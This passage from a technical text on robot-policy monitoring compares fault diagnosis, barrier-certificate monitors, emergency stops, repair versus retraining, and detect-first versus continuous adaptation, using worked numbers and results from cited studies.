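| Retrain, recent data weighted more | 0.428 | 0.225 |
| Replace the camera | 0.175 | 0.759 |

Replacing the camera barely reduces the error when the problem is a new airport. Retraining when the problem is a noisy camera is a more tempting mistake, because it removes about half of the error. A team that always retrained would see a clear improvement and might never inspect the camera, even though replacing it would reduce the remaining error by more than half.

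Hindy and colleagues also compared their method with scheduled maintenance, which carried out every response at fixed intervals. When changes and maintenance both came every 100 steps on average, there were 5.6 crashes with scheduled maintenance and none with their method. Doubling the frequency of maintenance gave a lower average error than their method, 0.248 against 0.281, but still led to 3.8 crashes. A change soon after maintenance could cause a crash within 45 steps, well before maintenance was next due.

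### Finding one bad sensor among many

On a walking robot, one bad reading can make the whole body move oddly, which makes the healthy sensors' readings unusual too. *When Black-Box Robot Policies Fail* (Ziegler, Özen and colleagues, 2026) therefore looks for the sensor that contributes most to the robot's unusual actions. It fits a simple model to a frozen walking policy without using the policy's weights. The model represents each joint command as a regular gait plus a correction that is largely a sum of contributions from the inputs.

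The method compares each correction with its normal value at the same point in the gait. If the two differ by more than two standard deviations, it adds up how far each sensor pushed the correction in the abnormal direction. Suppose a correction is 0.10 too high, and the thigh sensor accounts for 0.07 of this, the gyroscope for 0.04 and the rest for −0.01. The thigh sensor then gets the highest score.

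The software repairs only the suspected sensor's reading before it reaches the policy. If the reading normally varies during the gait, the software replaces it with the average healthy reading for that point in the gait. Otherwise, it usually estimates a constant error and subtracts it. The table compares ways of choosing which sensor to repair on a simulated Go2, a four-legged robot.

| How the sensor is chosen | Faults identified, out of 37 | Successful walks, out of 640 |
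|---|---|---|
| No repair | – | 259 |
| Most unusual readings | 8 | 248 |
| Largest contribution in the simple model | 27 | 429 |
| Sensitivity of the policy itself, which requires its internals | 33 | 408 |
| Faulty sensor already known | 37 | 451 |

Choosing the most unusual sensor was slightly worse than doing nothing. In these tests, the software diagnosed the fault from earlier recordings and repaired it in new runs. When the software had to detect, diagnose and repair the fault during the same run, the robot walked successfully in 382 runs. The software raised no false alarms in 64 healthy runs.

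The overall gain probably overstates how well the method works. Ziegler and colleagues chose ten of the faults partly because their method had done well on them in preliminary tests. Success rose from 32% to 76% for the repaired faults in this group, but only from 47% to 60% for the others. The method can also select only sensors, so if a motor weakened, it might replace a correct sensor reading with an average from healthy walking, which would not change when the robot stumbled.

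The cause may be the policy itself. For policies trained by imitation, Agia traces successes and failures to the demonstrations that most influenced them, which helps engineers decide which training data to keep.

### A safety certificate and an automatic stop

Cao and colleagues connect an alarm directly to a response. Their monitor checks a barrier certificate, a function B that assigns a number to every state. B must never be negative, must be at least 1 in every unsafe state, and must not increase on average from one step to the next. If all three conditions hold, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most the starting value of B. A robot that starts in a state where B is 0.05 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching an unsafe state.

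Engineers often train a neural network to act as B, so the third condition may be false from the start, or become false when the robot's dynamics change. The monitor tests this condition with an e-process. At each step, it multiplies the evidence by

1 + λ × (change in B)

where λ depends only on earlier steps and is at most 1 divided by the current value of B. With λ at 4, a rise of 0.1 in B multiplies the evidence by 1.4 and a fall of 0.1 multiplies it by 0.6. The monitor increases λ when B has recently been rising steadily, and sets it to zero when B has been falling.

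An alarm is evidence that the certificate no longer fits the robot's behaviour, but the robot may not be in danger. In one simulation, an added disturbance invalidated the certificate. The monitor raised an alarm in 47% of a million runs, yet none of them became unsafe.

The false-alarm guarantee assumes that the certificate is valid during healthy operation. Cao and colleagues trained each of their robot certificates on 20 healthy runs and acknowledge that this does not ensure validity. Their robot monitor also uses 134 exact values from the simulator, including object positions, which a real robot would have to estimate. The guarantee applies to each run separately. In the robot tests, Cao and colleagues lowered the alarm threshold early in each run to detect faults sooner, which raised the guaranteed limit on false alarms from 10% to about 27% per run. The monitor raised no alarms in 30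 healthy runs.

The simulated robot arm used the imitation-trained model π₀.₅ to open a drawer, put a bowl on a plate and put a wine bottle on a rack. A run counted as unsafe if the arm left a defined workspace. After an alarm, the robot stopped and locked its joints. Each row of the table covers 30 runs.

| Fault | Unsafe, no stop | Unsafe, with stop | Completed, no stop | Completed, with stop | Completed after correction |
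|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commands rotated by 90° | 12 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 23 |
| Commands rotated by 137° | 15 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Commands rotated by 180° | 24 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Rotated by 90°, small commands ignored | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Constant 10 N push | 0 | 0 | 12 | 10 | 20 |
| Constant 25 N push | 20 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| **All 180 runs** | **83** | **19** | **12** | **10** | **101** |

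The stop reduced unsafe runs from 83 to 19 but did not restore performance. The robot completed 6.7% of its tasks without the stop and 5.6% with it, compared with 26 of 30 when healthy. Under the weaker push, the stop prevented no unsafe runs and led the robot to complete two fewer tasks. Some faults moved the arm out of the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, or about two seconds, before enough evidence had accumulated to trigger the stop.

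The last column shows the results after adapting to the fault that raised the alarm. Cao and colleagues used three more runs with the same fault to estimate how commands now translated into movement, then adjusted the policy's commands to compensate. Only one of the 180 corrected runs became unsafe. This is a large improvement, but the faults suited the method. A simple linear correction can undo a rotation or a constant push, though it could not restore a lost camera image.

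Stopping early also leaves less data for the correction. In the bowl task with commands rotated by 137° or 180°, alarms came after 23 to 38 steps. The correction had 85 to 94 recorded transitions, and one of 20 corrected runs succeeded. A higher early threshold provided 115 to 141 transitions, and 16 runs succeeded. Across all the faults, however, 40 runs with the stop were unsafe at the higher threshold, compared with 19 at the lower one.

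### Stop, hand over, repair or retrain

Engineers can combine several responses, for example by stopping a robot first and repairing it later.

| Response | When it suits | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | The robot is safe when still | It may be holding a load or blocking a route |
| Simpler controller | The policy is the problem | It may rely on the same faulty sensor or motor |
| Person takes over | The cause is unclear and there is time | The person may arrive too late |
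| Repair | A part has worn, moved or failed | Engineers may replace the wrong part |
| Retrain | Lasting new conditions, measured correctly | The policy may learn to work around a hardware fault |
| Adapt online | Changes are frequent or need a fast response | Compensation may hide further damage |

A simpler controller that used the same sensor would not help the robot arm whose sensor reads 6 mm too low, because the arm would still stop in the same wrong place. A person would often be too slow to respond to the faults that Cao and colleagues tested. In the unsafe runs where an alarm came first, the arm left the workspace a median of 52 steps, or 2.6 seconds, after the alarm.

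*Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from Shanghai AI Laboratory, warns that stopping one robot may block another or interrupt the carrying of a shared load. Restarting has risks too. If a laboratory robot dispensed a liquid but lost the confirmation, repeating the command would double the dose. The robot should check the container before it continues, and ask for help if the cause is still unclear after a limited number of attempts.

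Recovery can greatly improve long tasks. *Physical AI* gives the example of a task with 50 stages, each of which succeeds 98% of the time. The whole task then succeeds only 36% of the time. If the robot detects 90% of failures and recovers from 80% of those, the success rate per stage becomes

0.98 + 0.02 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.9944

and the whole task succeeds 76% of the time. This assumes that failures are independent and that recovery leaves no hidden damage.

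Whether to repair or retrain depends on what caused the deviation. *Physical AI* recommends repairing and recalibrating a loose camera mount. If a robot keeps failing to open a new type of cap that its sensors measure correctly, further training may be better. Retraining after every deviation could teach the policy to compensate for a deteriorating machine.

The ensemble that Lemmel and colleagues trained to recover from a shifted joint reading illustrates the choice between correcting a fault and adapting to it. They note that a hard impact could cause such a shift, as could a failure of homing, the procedure that finds a joint's zero position. Repeating homing might remove the error immediately, whereas their ensemble needed many episodes of learning. If someone later corrected the sensor, the ensemble would have to adapt again.

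### How compensation hides wear

Suppose a controller must produce a movement of 0.5 and may send a command of at most 1. With a healthy motor, the command is 0.5. The motor loses half a percentage point of strength per week, as in the earlier walking example, and the controller sets its command by dividing the required movement by the motor's current strength.

| Week | Motor strength | Command | Movement with compensation | Movement without compensation |
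|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 40 | 80% | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 80 | 60% | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 50% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 120 | 40% | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 140 | 30% | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.15 |

If the reward depends only on the movement, it stays constant for 100 weeks while the controller compensates for the motor losing half its strength. The reward then falls because the controller can't compensate any further. A reward monitor couldn't detect the wear before week 100, even with unlimited data. Without compensation, the movement would shrink from the first week, and the monitor could detect the wear much earlier.

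The owner should therefore monitor the size of the compensation as well as the reward. By week 20, the command has risen from 0.50 to 0.56. If that rise continued in a straight line, the command would reach its limit in week 180. It reaches the limit in week 100 because each further loss of strength requires a larger increase. The motor's estimated strength, 0.5 divided by the command, gives a better forecast because it falls steadily. It drops from 100% to 90% over the first 20 weeks, and at that rate it reaches 50%, where the command is at its limit, in week 100.

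A larger command could result from a worn motor or a heavier load. Regularly testing the same movement with no load would help to tell these causes apart. The internal estimates in systems such as RMA have no simple physical meaning, but engineers could still record them and check whether they drift during a standard test.

Compensation can also cause trouble after a repair. If an engineer fits a new motor in week 100 and the controller keeps its old estimate, the first command is 1 and the arm moves twice as far as intended. The engineer should reset the estimate when replacing the motor.

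### New reference data after each update

A monitor's reference data describes a particular policy running on particular hardware. Changing the policy's weights changes its actions, the states it visits and probably its rewards. Suppose the cleaning robot's average speed was 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and an update raises the average to 1.2. A typical reading is now two standard deviations above the old average, so the monitor may raise an alarm because the robot has improved.

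Outdated reference data can also hide a decline. If an update raises the robot's success rate from 90% to 97%, and a fault then lowers it to 91%, a monitor that still uses the old target of 90% would probably not raise an alarm.

Collecting new reference data takes time. A robot that cleans once a night would take ten months to collect the 300 or so episodes that Greenberg and Mannor needed. If its policy changed every month, a monitor that requires this much data would never have enough from the current version. The robot could still use tests whose meaning doesn't depend on the policy, such as a fixed success target or the motor's response to a standard movement.

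Replacing all the old reference data with data from a worn robot would make the wear look normal. If performance fell by 2% between updates and each update reset the baseline, the total decline after ten updates would be about 18%, but no single comparison would show more than 2%. The owner should keep the original hardware measurements and performance target, and collect new data only to describe the updated policy's normal behaviour.

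*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) develops a test that compares a continually updated model with the original. The test tracks the losses of the successive adapted models and raises an alarm when a lower bound on their average risk exceeds an upper bound on the original model's risk. It therefore allows harmless updates but can detect a lasting decline from the original model's performance. When correct answers are unavailable, one version uses a measure based on the model's uncertainty instead. Like the ranking tests described earlier, the method assumes independent data.

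For owners of several robots, *Physical AI* recommends updating a small group first while the others keep the previous version. If performance declines in both groups, the surroundings may have changed. If it declines only in the updated group, the update is the more likely cause. Owners should also separate the results by hardware version, because the average can improve even when one type of gripper is failing.

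### Detect first or adapt continuously

Adaptation and monitoring have different requirements and can interfere with each other:

| | Adaptation | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| What it requires | A useful learning signal or a response prepared in training, and enough remaining motor strength | Reference data or a performance target, and a safe response to an alarm |
| When it fails | The signal is wrong, the fault is outside what it can correct, or compensation reaches its limit | The measured quantity doesn't change, harm comes before the alarm, or the reference data is outdated |
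| How it can weaken the other | It hides the decline that a reward monitor needs | An early stop leaves less data for learning |

One way to combine adaptation and monitoring is to leave the policy unchanged until an alarm goes off, then diagnose the problem and adapt if necessary. The other is to adapt all the time and monitor the result.

| | Detect first, then adapt | Adapt continuously |
|---|---|---|
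| Case for it | Engineers can check for a hardware fault and keep using a tested policy in the meantime | The policy can respond without waiting for an alarm and follow changes too small to detect |
| Case against it | Performance suffers during the detection delay | Learning can hide faults, cause new errors and make earlier tests obsolete |
| Where it suits | Rare changes, dangerous practice, repairable hardware | Frequent or gradual changes, safe practice, reliable feedback |

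Waiting can be surprisingly harmful when performance declines only slightly. The table uses the detection delays calculated earlier for a robot that succeeds 90% of the time when healthy.

| Success rate after the change | Episodes before an alarm | Successes lost before the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30 | 6 |
| 80% | 100 | 10 |
| 85% | 380 | 19 |
| 88% | 2,200 | 44 |

A smaller decline in success rate causes fewer extra failures per episode, but it takes so much longer to detect that it causes more in total. Suppose continuous adaptation corrects every change immediately, but its exploratory actions cause one extra failure per 100 episodes. Waiting for an alarm is then better if drops to 70% happen less than once in 600 episodes. For drops to 88%, the threshold is once in 4,400 episodes.

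This comparison ignores the time needed to learn a correction, which could favour either approach. It also treats all failures as equal. A robot on an oily floor may need to adjust its gait within a second, before any cautious test can give a result. A robot carrying hot liquid should not try new actions just to avoid a small loss of reward.

Engineers can use both approaches at different speeds. A limited correction prepared in training can respond immediately, while engineers change the policy's weights only after a diagnosis and new tests. If the correction keeps growing, it can trigger an inspection before reaching its limit. Cao and colleagues' results support correcting a policy after an alarm, but their experiment did not include a continuously adapting policy under the same faults, so it doesn't show which order works better.
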